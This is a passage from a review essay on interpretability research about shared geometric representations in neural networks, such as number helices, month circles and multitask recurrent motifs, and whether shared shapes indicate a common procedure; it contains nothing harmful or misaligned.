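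Both halves of that conclusion need better controls. For these measures, the researchers used activations from individual sentences rather than averaging them for each number. The main components therefore include differences in wording, which can vary between two sets of sentences even if the model represents the numbers in the same subspace for both. An overlap of 0.2 isn't especially low, since 30 random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would capture about 1% of the variance.

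The high correlations may partly reflect the small number of sentences. Five sentences for each of nine numbers give 45 points, which span at most 44 dimensions after centring. If the researchers kept 30 components per task, at least 16 of the 30 correlations would equal 1 even for random data. With 20 components, the average for random data would still be about 0.6. The researchers report a shuffled baseline for the shape comparison but not for these correlations.

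They also never intervened on the models, so nobody knows whether a converted activation would work in the other task. The number was already in the sentence, so the models didn't have to perform the tasks, and "task" here means something closer to "context".

### One helix, several operations

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied prompts that do require an answer. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activation for a number a as

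h_a ≈ C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix that they fitted to the activations. This is a helix with four periods instead of one, described by nine terms.

To test it, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the activation the helix gives for a, and measured how much the model's score for the answer to a + b rose. The helix still worked when they fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

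They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J, with other nine-term descriptions for comparison.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
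| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x, if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix did best for addition and subtraction. It did no better than a polynomial, which has no periodic terms, for division, and it recovered only about two-thirds of the full effect for multiplication.

Kantamneni and Tegmark refitted the helix for each task, but five of the six prompts are identical up to and including *a*. GPT-J's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at *a* is the same whether a minus sign or a multiplication sign comes next. Those five tasks therefore necessarily share a representation of *a*. The differences in the table must come mostly from which parts of that representation each operation uses, although the range of numbers also varied a little. Multiplication seems to depend on something in the activation that the helix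 leaves out.

A shared representation of the input is therefore weak evidence of a shared procedure, but for addition there is also evidence about the procedure itself. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final token. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that into an answer. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too high by exactly 10. These errors fit a readout with a period of 10, which gives high scores to answers with the right last digit.

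Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but that label goes beyond their evidence. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and Zhong and colleagues had shown that networks with equally clean circles can combine them by a different method, called Pizza. The helix for a + b also had weaker effects in Llama, which Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect uses a modified algorithm.

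### Whether models agree on the periods

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families to test whether they share the same periodic pattern. The distances between numbers matched across models better than the distances between 1,000 random word pieces did. All eight models also had the same 63 strongest frequencies, out of about 500. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, but two random sets of 63 frequencies would share only about eight.

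The researchers then trained a probe that assumes a sum of waves. When they refitted it to days and months, leaving out one item at a time, it recovered six of the seven days and eleven of the twelve months in every model. The item it missed was always the first in the list, even when they reversed the order, so they suspect the probe fails at zero.

When a model got a multiplication or division problem wrong, the researchers pushed its activations towards the pattern for the right answer. With the best choice of layer and strength, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. They had to know the right answer in advance and fit a probe for each operation. The experiment shows that wave-like patterns can influence the answers in both operations, but not that the operations share one pattern.

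*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about matching frequencies. The researchers found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including older word embeddings and even a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and used linear probes to read each number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, stayed at chance, although its period-10 peak was larger than the transformer's.

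A simple embedding shows how this can happen. Write a number as its last digit r plus ten times the remaining part m, and place it on a line at

e = Ar + Bm

A sets the strength of the period-10 peak, and B has no effect on it. The peak is therefore the same whether A is 1 and B is tiny or both are 1. In the first case, numbers with the same last digit sit together. In the second, 19, 28 and 37 all land on 10, so the position doesn't determine the last digit.

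Fu and colleagues count the modular-addition study by Nanda and colleagues among those that inferred structure from such peaks. That is a little unfair, since Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies and found that the network failed without them. The warning applies more directly to inferring that two models share a representation from the fact that their frequencies match.

### Motifs reused across fifteen tasks

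Small recurrent networks provide better evidence that tasks can share machinery. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks on 15 tasks borrowed from experiments on people and animals. In one task, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction θ, holds it through a delay and responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction, θ + π. A separate input signals which task to perform.

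Here, "dynamical motif" means a pattern of activity over time that carries out part of a task. For example, a network remembers a direction using a ring of fixed points, one for each direction, and the network's state stays near the point it reaches. The term covers what the ring does as well as its shape, so it means more than "geometric motif".

To find out whether two tasks used the same ring, the researchers blended the two task signals:

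u(α) = (1 − α)u_A + αu_B

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and followed the fixed points. Between MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the ring persisted throughout. Between DelayAnti and ReactPro, the relevant fixed point jumped far away and changed stability. So a smooth path between two tasks is not guaranteed even when one network performs both. A jump is less conclusive than a smooth path, because another way of blending the signals might avoid it.

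The researchers also silenced groups of units. Silencing a group that was active during delayed responses impaired only the tasks that required a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the network still took in the direction normally, but the ring no longer rotated to drive the response. The boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary, and in two of the six examples the researchers silenced two neighbouring groups together.

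The strongest evidence comes from how quickly networks learn a new task. The researchers trained networks on tasks other than MemoryAnti, froze everything they had learned, and then trained only the signal for MemoryAnti, so any solution had to use the existing connections. Networks that had learned just DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which together contain the parts of MemoryAnti, learned it about as quickly as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction were much slower, and those with no earlier training learned slowly or failed.

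Noise-free networks nearly ten times larger still shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. The tasks may explain much of it, because their designers built them from overlapping parts. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026), a later paper, also found a ring-like memory in a network trained on 15 tasks from this family, but warned that its diagnostic couldn't establish reuse without further analysis of each task.

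Comparing activity and fixed points can miss differences in how a network is connected. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) illustrates this with pairs of simple networks like these:

x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + cy_t and y_{t+1} = 0.8y_t

One network has c = 0 and the other has c = 1. Their update matrices have the same eigenvalues, and the networks behave identically if y starts at zero. But a small change to y affects x only in the second network. Silencing units or retraining part of a network can reveal such differences, so the experiments in which Driscoll and colleagues did this matter more than the similar plots.

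### Reused circuits in language models

Nobody has an equally complete account of reuse in a language model. Hu and colleagues, in their paper on the logic of inference, cite two 2024 studies, by Merullo and colleagues and by Tigges and colleagues, for examples of circuits that keep the same algorithm while their components change. If such circuits are common, counting shared heads will underestimate how much two tasks have in common. It could also overestimate it, because one head can do different jobs in different contexts.

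More recent work covers tasks closer to Bassi and Tomar's. Feucht and colleagues found an addition circuit that serves more than one kind of prompt, and Dunefsky and colleagues traced countdown heads that do the same. Both findings are more direct evidence of shared machinery than a match between two curves.

### Moving a value from one task to another

A transplant experiment could test whether the model uses a shared shape. For example, task A could consist of sentences about quantities, such as the one about apples, and task B could be addition.

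1. Average the activations for each number in each task, and describe every average by its coordinates along a few main directions. Call these z_A(v) and z_B(v) for the number v.
2. Choose some of the numbers and fit a linear map from A to B, by finding the M and m that minimise Σ ‖Mz_A(v) + m − z_B(v)‖².
3. Take a number that played no part in the fitting, such as 7, and convert its coordinates from task A. Run the model on 4 + 2 and put the converted coordinates in place of those for 4, leaving the rest of the activation alone.
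4. Check whether the model now answers 9.

Holding some numbers out of the fit is essential because nine averages span at most eight dimensions, and a linear map with an offset can usually match nine such points to any other nine exactly. With only three coordinates, the map has 12 parameters and each number supplies three equations, so four numbers are enough to determine it and five remain for testing.

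Even then, success with 7 could mean little if the fitting included 6 and 8, because the map would put 7 roughly midway between them on any two smooth curves. Researchers could avoid this by holding back a whole block of numbers, or by checking that the transplant beats simple interpolation between task B's own values. They could also check that a map fitted to shuffled numbers fails.

If the transplant works without a map, the two tasks use the same subspace in the same way. If it works only with a map, the shape carries information that task B can use, but the researcher supplied the map, and the model may contain nothing that performs the same translation. Separate components may still read the number in each task.

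There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that follows all these steps, though a paper on another subject could easily contain one. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) comes closest. It patches activations from a task that computes g′(f(x′)) into one that computes g(f(x)), where f is the shared intermediate step. If the activation carries the intermediate value f(x′), the patch should raise the score of g(f(x′)), and the paper interprets such rises as evidence that it does. But a patch from a task called "plus-10-times-2" into "plus-100-times-2" mainly raised the score of the first task's own answer, so it may have carried a finished answer instead of a reusable value. The experiment also moved whole activations, with no fitted map, so it couldn't test for a particular shape.

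Štefánik and colleagues ran a similar test with probes, without changing the model. In a small Llama model, probes trained on numbers in ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts worked poorly on ordinary text. A map fitted to a few neat templates might also transfer poorly, even if the two tasks share a shape. A failed transplant would be stronger evidence against sharing if the map had been fitted on varied text.

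### Why separate subspaces can serve one procedure

A model may use separate subspaces for two tasks even if it solves them in the same way, because it may need to keep their values distinct. Suppose it has to record a count of 42 characters and a column number of 3 at the same token. If it adds both along one direction, the total is 45, which could equally mean 40 and 5. If it uses perpendicular directions, it can recover each value separately.

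One component can still read both. Let the columns of U_A and U_B be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, with every column of one perpendicular to every column of the other. A head with the weights

W = P(U_Aᵀ + U_Bᵀ)

turns the activation U_A z into Pz, and does exactly the same to U_B z. It responds identically to a value from either task, provided only one is present at a time. Two unrelated heads could also read the two subspaces, so a low overlap doesn't settle whether the tasks share machinery.

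During the delay in MemoryPro, the ring lies in directions that have no effect on the output. When the signal to respond arrives, it rotates into directions that drive the output. This lets the network remember the stimulus direction without responding too early. Driscoll and colleagues think that networks place motifs that could interfere with each other in perpendicular subspaces because good performance requires it.

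Not all of their results favour this reading. Tasks that shared a motif usually had overlapping activity, and DelayAnti and ReactPro, which shared no motif, had little overlap. Low overlap was therefore a fairly good sign of different computation in those networks. Tasks may have been able to share a subspace without interfering because each trial involved only one task.

Hu, Niu and Varma also explain the separate subspaces they found as a way to avoid interference, but they didn't test this. Each number appeared in a sentence about one task, so there was usually no second value at that token to confuse it with. Separation could still stop later components from treating a quantity as a position in a sequence. Researchers could test this by rotating the representations of numbers from one kind of sentence into the subspace of another and checking whether the model then makes such mistakes.

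## Where shared geometry comes from

Two models can share a geometric motif without sharing a procedure if both got the motif from a common source. The obvious candidate is training text, because language models of different designs learn from much the same writing. But some motifs may also come from the task of prediction, or from properties that most networks have in common.

### How word counts can make a circle

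Some words occur near each other more often than chance would predict. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measure this for words i and j with

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the two words and P_ij is how often they occur close together. M_ij is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that tend to appear together.

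Older methods such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it is in. In effect, they fit these vectors so that the dot product of the vectors for words i and j is close to M_ij. We can therefore use a 12 × 12 table of M values to predict how the vectors for the months will be arranged.

Suppose each entry in the table depends only on how far apart the two months are around the year. January and February then have the same entry as November and December, or December and January. Let C(m) be the entry for months that are m apart, with C(m) = C(−m) because direction doesn't matter. The table is then a circulant matrix, which means each row is the row above it shifted one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

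An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of twelve numbers that the matrix only rescales. To find one, number the months j = 0 to 11 and try a wave that repeats k times a year, cos(w_k j), where w_k = 2πk/12. Multiplying it by the matrix gives, for month j,

Σ_m C(m) cos(w_k(j + m)) = cos(w_k j) Σ_m C(m) cos(w_k m) − sin(w_k j) Σ_m C(m) sin(w_k m)

where m runs over the twelve possible shifts. The last sum is zero, because the terms for m and −m cancel. That leaves the original wave multiplied by

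λ_k = Σ_m C(m) cos(w_k m)

The same steps work for sin(w_k j), with the same λ_k, so each cosine has a matching sine. To reproduce the table, the vectors use these waves as coordinates, each scaled by the square root of λ_k. The leading pair places month j at

√(λ_k/6) × (cos(w_k j), sin(w_k j))

If the leading pair has k = 1, this is a circle with the months in calendar order.

The symmetry guarantees that the coordinates are waves, but C determines which wave is largest. For example, if C falls in equal steps from 1.5 for a month with itself to −1.5 for months half a year apart, λ_1 is about 7.5, the next largest eigenvalue is 1.0, and the circle accounts for 83% of the variance. A tendency for nearby months to appear together is therefore enough to produce a circle of months. The same mathematics explains the horseshoe shapes in PCA plots.

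A different wave comes first in one musical example. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the derivation to other kinds of symmetry and applies it to the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Shifting all the chords by the same interval, or swapping major and minor by inversion, left their co-occurrence roughly unchanged. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor. Neighbours on each circle are a fifth (seven semitones) apart rather than one semitone.

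The vectors matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Both came from the same counts, so the match mainly shows how symmetrical Bach's chords are. Storan and colleagues also report a match of 0.91 for ChordBERT, a language model for chords, but they derived that prediction from the model's own activations. This result is evidence that the activations are symmetrical, but not that the counts caused the symmetry.

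### The months without a language model

Karkada and colleagues computed word vectors from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, and the months formed a circle much like the one in Gemma-2-2B. A circle of months therefore doesn't require a transformer, or any layers. Storan and colleagues got the same result from only 17 million words. The median angle between neighbouring months on their circle was 31°, and perfect spacing would be 30°.

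May was out of place in the Wikipedia vectors because "may" is also a verb. It was also out of place in Gemma when the month names were given alone. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion shrank through the layers. Gemma's circle may come from word counts, but the model also used context to correct May's position.

Karkada and colleagues then changed the counts to test their explanation. They set the entry for every pair of months to zero, as if months never affected each other's chances of appearing, and recomputed the vectors. With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words had supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" is more common near "December" than near "August", while "beach" is more common near "August". Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but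 the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The circle therefore comes from more than a table of month pairs. The time of year affects how often many words appear, and the word vectors recover it from all of those words. This is good causal evidence about word vectors. Karkada and colleagues did not retrain Gemma on altered text, so the evidence for Gemma is only that the shapes look alike.

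Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts that they lie on an open, rippled curve, and in the Wikipedia vectors they do. But the curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that a gap of one year doesn't mean the same thing there as elsewhere. If years lay on a curve only because it helped a model calculate with dates, we would have no reason to expect these kinks.

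GPT-2 also departs from the symmetry by spacing the years of the twentieth century further apart as they approach the present, as Modell and colleagues found in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. Distances along the curve that represents these years fit a logarithmic scale measured back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, with a correlation of 0.99. The assumption that only the gap between two years matters is therefore an approximation.

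### Day and month circles that models use

Researchers found such circles in language models before anyone derived them from word counts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE features that point in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week formed a circle in the activations rebuilt from one group, and the months formed a circle in those rebuilt from another.

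Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the day questions and 12 of the month questions right, so GPT-2 apparently can't do the arithmetic even though it has the circles.

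For the other two models, the researchers intervened at the token for the starting day or month. They moved its activation to the point on an ideal circle for a different day or month, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. If the models use the circle to represent the day, then in a prompt asking for two days after Monday, moving the point to Thursday should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, the intervention shifted the models' preferences towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle.

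This is much stronger evidence than the shape alone, because the model had almost no source for the starting day except the circle. But it doesn't show that the model gets the answer by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, answers such questions with the circuit it uses for ordinary sums, so in that model the circle may only supply the starting month. Llama 3 8B and Mistral also both failed at prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so the procedure they use for weekdays did not carry over to the same problem in mathematical notation.

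Engels and colleagues also reported that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues later found that phrases unrelated to time cause shifts of similar size, so the shift towards Tuesday is weak evidence for a continuous circle.

### What an optimal predictor has to track

Word counts explain the character count less naturally, because no word means "42 characters into the line" and the model has to compute the count from context. Another explanation starts from what a model needs to know to predict its text.

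In one example, a machine with three hidden states, A, B and C, writes the text one letter at a time. In state A, it writes "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" and "c" with probability 0.1 each. States B and C favour "b" and "c" in the same way. After each letter, the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05.

A reader who sees only the letters can do no better than to keep a probability for each state and update it after every letter. Let η be the row of three probabilities. Let T^(x) be a matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the machine, starting in state s, writes x and moves to s′. After the letter x, the update is

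η_new = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of the letter x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule applied one letter at a time.

A reader who starts with equal probabilities for the three states and sees an "a" should update to (0.73, 0.135, 0.135). If the next letter is "b", the probabilities become about (0.37, 0.52, 0.11). Because the probabilities add up to 1, they give a point in a simplex (here a triangle), where each corner represents certainty about one state. Different texts lead to different points, which together can form an intricate pattern.

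Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on text from hidden-state processes and found such patterns, some of them fractal, in the residual stream. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the work to recurrent networks, including LSTMs. For each process, they calculated the correct probabilities after every sequence and fitted one linear map, with an offset, from a network's activations to those probabilities. The maps recovered the same geometry from transformers and recurrent networks. The maps fitted poorly for networks with random weights, so the geometry came from training rather than from the architecture or the fitting.

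The shape can differ from a simplex. An ordinary machine would need infinitely many hidden states to produce one of the processes studied, but the mathematics of a single quantum bit describes it compactly. The possible beliefs about its state lie on a flat slice through a ball, and the trained networks reproduced that slice. The networks were ordinary software, and "quantum" refers only to the description they matched. This result supports the idea that the shape follows from the process that produced the data.

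Riechers and colleagues go further and claim that any network that learns to predict well represents this geometry. But an optimal predictor needs only the information in the probabilities, and it could store that information in a form that no linear map can read. A transformer might not even need to store all of it. In the endlessly repeating sequence "aabaab...", the next letter is "a" both after a "b" and after the first "a" of a pair, but the letter after that differs. A recurrent network has to carry this difference in its state. A transformer can look back at the earlier letters whenever it needs to, so at each position it could store only the probabilities for the next letter. Optimal prediction therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that a transformer will have this geometry.

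### Several hidden variables at once

Real text depends on many hidden variables, which can combine in many ways. Five variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so tracking every combination takes 243 probabilities. If the variables are independent given the text so far, a model can represent each one in its own two-dimensional triangle, using ten dimensions in total without losing information. For such variables with d_1, d_2, … states, the model needs the sum of (d_n − 1) numbers instead of the product of the d's.

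*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), from the same research group, calls the resulting prediction the Factored World Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that transformers will represent each independent part of the hidden state in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies the idea to two agents that respond to each other. It proves that beliefs about the two agents can stay separate even as they interact, and reports that transformers trained on such exchanges develop separable linear representations of them.

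If the hypothesis is right, a model that represents both the character count and the bracket depth should do so in perpendicular subspaces, whether or not the same attention heads process both.

But the theory doesn't fully explain the character-count curve. A model that knows the count exactly is at one of the 150 equally distant corners of a simplex. That simplex needs 149 dimensions, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve mostly fits into six, with neighbouring counts close together. The need to predict line breaks can explain why Haiku tracks the count, but explaining the curve also requires the shortage of room that Gurnee and colleagues described. Haiku may lose little by placing 42 next to 43, since both counts usually lead to the same prediction.

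### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models of many kinds are converging on the same representation of the world. As Yadav summarises their evidence, the larger vision and language models get, the more they agree about which inputs are similar. The suggested reason is that pictures and text both record the same world. In a related explanation, Maiorca says that models trained on similar data have to draw the same distinctions to succeed.

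Under a stronger version of the hypothesis, the shared geometry is enough to translate one model's representations into another's without any matched examples. Jha and colleagues reported such translations between text-embedding models in 2025. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, tested this idea on brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. They built a separate space for each person from responses to photographs that only that person had seen, then looked for a rotation that would line up two people's spaces using only the arrangement of points in each.

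They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the method ranked all 515 by how closely the other person's response to each matched it. The right photograph came first 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. Training on matched examples raised the figure only to 88%.

This is impressive evidence that two spaces can share much of their overall geometry, but it is less useful for explaining a particular motif. The distances between photographs correlated at only 0.63 across people, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues point out that a method can identify individual images without the full set of distances matching. Most similarities could likewise match between two language models that arrange bracket depths differently. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a shared world from that of a shared anatomy.

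The hypothesis has critics. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* warned against inferring general convergence from one rising score, and Fu and colleagues found the same periodic patterns in language models and in plain counts of numbers. The hypothesis also doesn't predict which shape a variable will take, while Karkada and colleagues' theory does and can therefore be contradicted more easily by data.

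### What the design of a network contributes

A transformer needs a way to represent the order of its tokens, and the method can introduce its own shape. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding. According to Engels and colleagues, Yedidia (2023) found that these position vectors form a helix. GPT-2's residual stream therefore contains a helix before the first layer. The character count rises with position along the first line of a text, so its centroids could lie along part of that helix even if the model never counted characters. Researchers can check for this by comparing tokens that have the same position but different counts.

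Newer models such as Gemma-2 and Qwen3 use rotary encoding, which turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If R_p is the rotation for position p, the comparison between a query q at position p and a key k at position r is

(R_p q) · (R_r k) = q · (R_{r−p} k)

so position enters only through the distance r − p. This design does impose circles, but only inside the comparison. The rotated queries and keys never enter the residual stream, so rotary encoding can't directly arrange the centroids there. It could still affect which arrangements are useful to the heads.

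Shared geometry can also come from the way models split text into tokens. Karkada and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B gave similar activations to 1735, 1835 and 1935 because it splits years into single digits. In its representations of US states, the largest component mostly separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names. The researchers left that component out of their maps. Two models that split words in the same way could share such a pattern without having learned anything similar about geography.

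Modell and colleagues suggest that representations curve for a reason that applies to nearly all networks. Later components read a representation by taking weighted sums of its coordinates. If values lie along a straight line, such a sum can't peak at a middle value. If the representation of a value z also contains z², the sum can give z − z², which peaks at z = 0.5. Adding higher powers lets the sum produce more functions and bends the curve through more dimensions. Transformers and recurrent networks both read their activations this way, so both could benefit from curved representations. However, Modell and colleagues' experiments tested whether distances along the curves match distances between concepts, not whether this is why the curves bend.

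A network's design can also affect the shape it forms. The modular-addition networks all did the same task, but they formed a torus or a disc depending on how they combined their two inputs.

### Whether inherited geometry is principled

Suppose a model represents the months as a circle because of regularities in its training text. One view is that the circle is still principled, because good prediction requires the information the circle represents. For example, the time of year helps predict whether "ski" or "beach" is more likely. A single hidden variable for the time of year can also replace many separate associations between words.

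On the opposing view, the circle is only a by-product of training, and it might remain in a model whether or not any later component uses it. Word vectors have the circle without performing any procedure, and GPT-2 has it but can't count forward from a given month.

GPT-2's failure is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears. It shows that GPT-2 can't use the circle for arithmetic, but GPT-2 might still use it to choose seasonal words. To rule that out, researchers would have to remove the circle and check whether GPT-2's predictions of ordinary text got worse. The first view also has a gap, because a predictor needs the time of year but could store it in a form other than a circle. The derivation from word counts explains why training produces the circle, but doesn't show that any computation depends on it.

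Mistral represents the weekdays in a circle, and this circle affects its answers to arithmetic questions. The circle may well have come from word counts too, so a motif's origin doesn't determine whether a model uses it.

An experiment could separate the influence of co-occurrence in text from that of arithmetic. Researchers could invent twelve month names and train a model on text in which the names' co-occurrence follows one circular order, along with arithmetic questions whose answers follow a different one. The order in which the trained model arranged the names would show which influence had set the geometry. The model might also keep both orders, as circles in different subspaces. Researchers could then remove each circle in turn to test whether the model used only the arithmetic one to answer the questions.

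## From shared motifs to principled representation: the argument tested

A model can learn from text to represent the months as a circle. Whether this representation counts as principled depends partly on what "principled" means, and the literature supports at least three senses.

### Three senses of "principled"

Beckmann and Queloz call a model's understanding principled when a compact circuit gives the right answers for a whole class of cases (the unifying sense). Bassi and Tomar seem to use the word for a form that isn't specific to one task or model (the recurring sense). Work on optimal prediction suggests a third sense, in which a form is principled if a theory of the best possible solution predicts it (the optimal sense).

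The network that adds modulo 113 is principled in the unifying sense, but it performs only one task, so it gives no evidence that its form recurs across tasks. The circle of months recurs in several language models and even in plain word vectors, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use it to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8, then converting 14 to February.

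A representation can also be optimal without recurring across tasks. For text generated by a machine with three hidden states, the theory of prediction implies that the optimal representation is a particular pattern of points in a triangle. A different machine has a different optimal pattern, so each pattern is specific to its task.

If "principled" means recurring, Bassi and Tomar's suggestion is true almost by definition, since a form that recurs across tasks and designs can't be peculiar to one of them. The suggestion is substantive only if recurrence is evidence of a general procedure, so from here on "principled" has the unifying sense.

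### Sharing without a principle, and a principle without sharing

Many networks can share a representation that isn't part of any general procedure. If nearly every photograph of a seabird in a training set shows water, networks of any design could learn to detect water and answer "seabird", and their representations of the classes might match closely. Those networks would all misclassify a gull photographed in a car park.

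In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy (2025) studied misleading rules of this kind, known as shortcuts, in four families of image classifier. The shallow layers mostly encoded the spurious features, while the deeper layers mostly forgot the useful ones. The pattern varied between datasets and designs, so the study doesn't show that the networks had identical shortcuts. But flawed training data affected designs as different as convolutional networks and transformers, so agreement between such designs doesn't guarantee that they have learned a principle.

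A principle doesn't have to be shared across networks either. The modulo-113 circuit would still get the same sums right if no other trained network existed.

### The argument in five premises

Bassi and Tomar give only a condition and a conclusion. To get from one to the other, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. The tasks or models have the same motif, under a stated grade of sameness.
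2. The motif isn't a product of how researchers measured it.
3. The model uses the motif in each task.
4. Shared training data or shared design doesn't explain the sharing better than a common procedure does.
5. The same operation on the motif serves each task, and it works on new cases.

If all five hold, the motif belongs to a general procedure and isn't just a shape that several procedures happen to have in common.

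### Whether the motif is the same

Whether representations count as the same often depends on how researchers measure similarity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four studies of convergence that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. In one of them, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected similarity scores for the values that shuffled data would produce. After the correction, agreement on which items were nearest neighbours still rose with model size, but the upward trend in several geometric measures largely disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* similarly found that relational structure converged at both local and global scales, but that convergence weakened substantially as the test required closer agreement in distances.

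A defender of the argument can reply that the grade that matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Two loops are enough to support the claim that two variables are cyclic, but a claim about a common procedure requires the loops to play the same causal role.

Bassi and Tomar didn't measure how closely the shapes from different tasks match. Researchers could settle the premise by choosing a similarity measure and a threshold in advance, then checking whether the motifs match each other better than they match those of unrelated variables in the same models.

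### Whether measurement created it

PCA can produce wave patterns from smooth data, and one outlying centroid can make a scattered group look like a line. Similarity scores also have artefacts. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs. They described each model with 50 dimensions, each a list of weights showing how strongly every photograph belonged to it. Because none of the weights was negative, even unrelated lists had some similarity. The researchers shuffled the photographs to estimate the similarity expected by chance, then corrected the scores for it.

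The test data can also mislead. In Bassi and Tomar's synthetic bracket data, a round bracket closes every opening bracket, whatever its type. They call this a minor inconsistency, but a model that matches brackets by type could reasonably track a depth that differs from the label.

Researchers can still measure motifs despite these problems, because each artefact leaves signs they can look for. They can repeat the whole analysis on untrained networks, with labels shifted along each text, and with outlying values removed. A motif that passes all these checks could still come from an artefact nobody has thought of, but critics would then need to identify that artefact.

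### Whether each task uses it

A motif may be clearest in one layer but have its causal effect in another. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examined how models separate numbers with different digit counts, such as 9 and 10. The separation was clearest in layers 16 to 27, but patching there changed the model's confidence by only 0.01 to 0.06. The geometry had its causal effect in early layers, while it was still forming.

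Feucht and colleagues found a similar mismatch with months. They located the subspace that held the starting month at the last token of the question and swapped its contents between questions. Just before the MLP in layer 18, the swap changed the answer as predicted almost every time. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the model had already combined the month with the number to be added. If it did so by moving around the circle, the circle should have been present at the last token around layer 18. The researchers found a circle at the word "August", but they couldn't reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

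One reply is that supplying an input is also a use, and Engels and colleagues' interventions suggest that the circle supplies the starting month. The premise therefore has to specify what the motif does.

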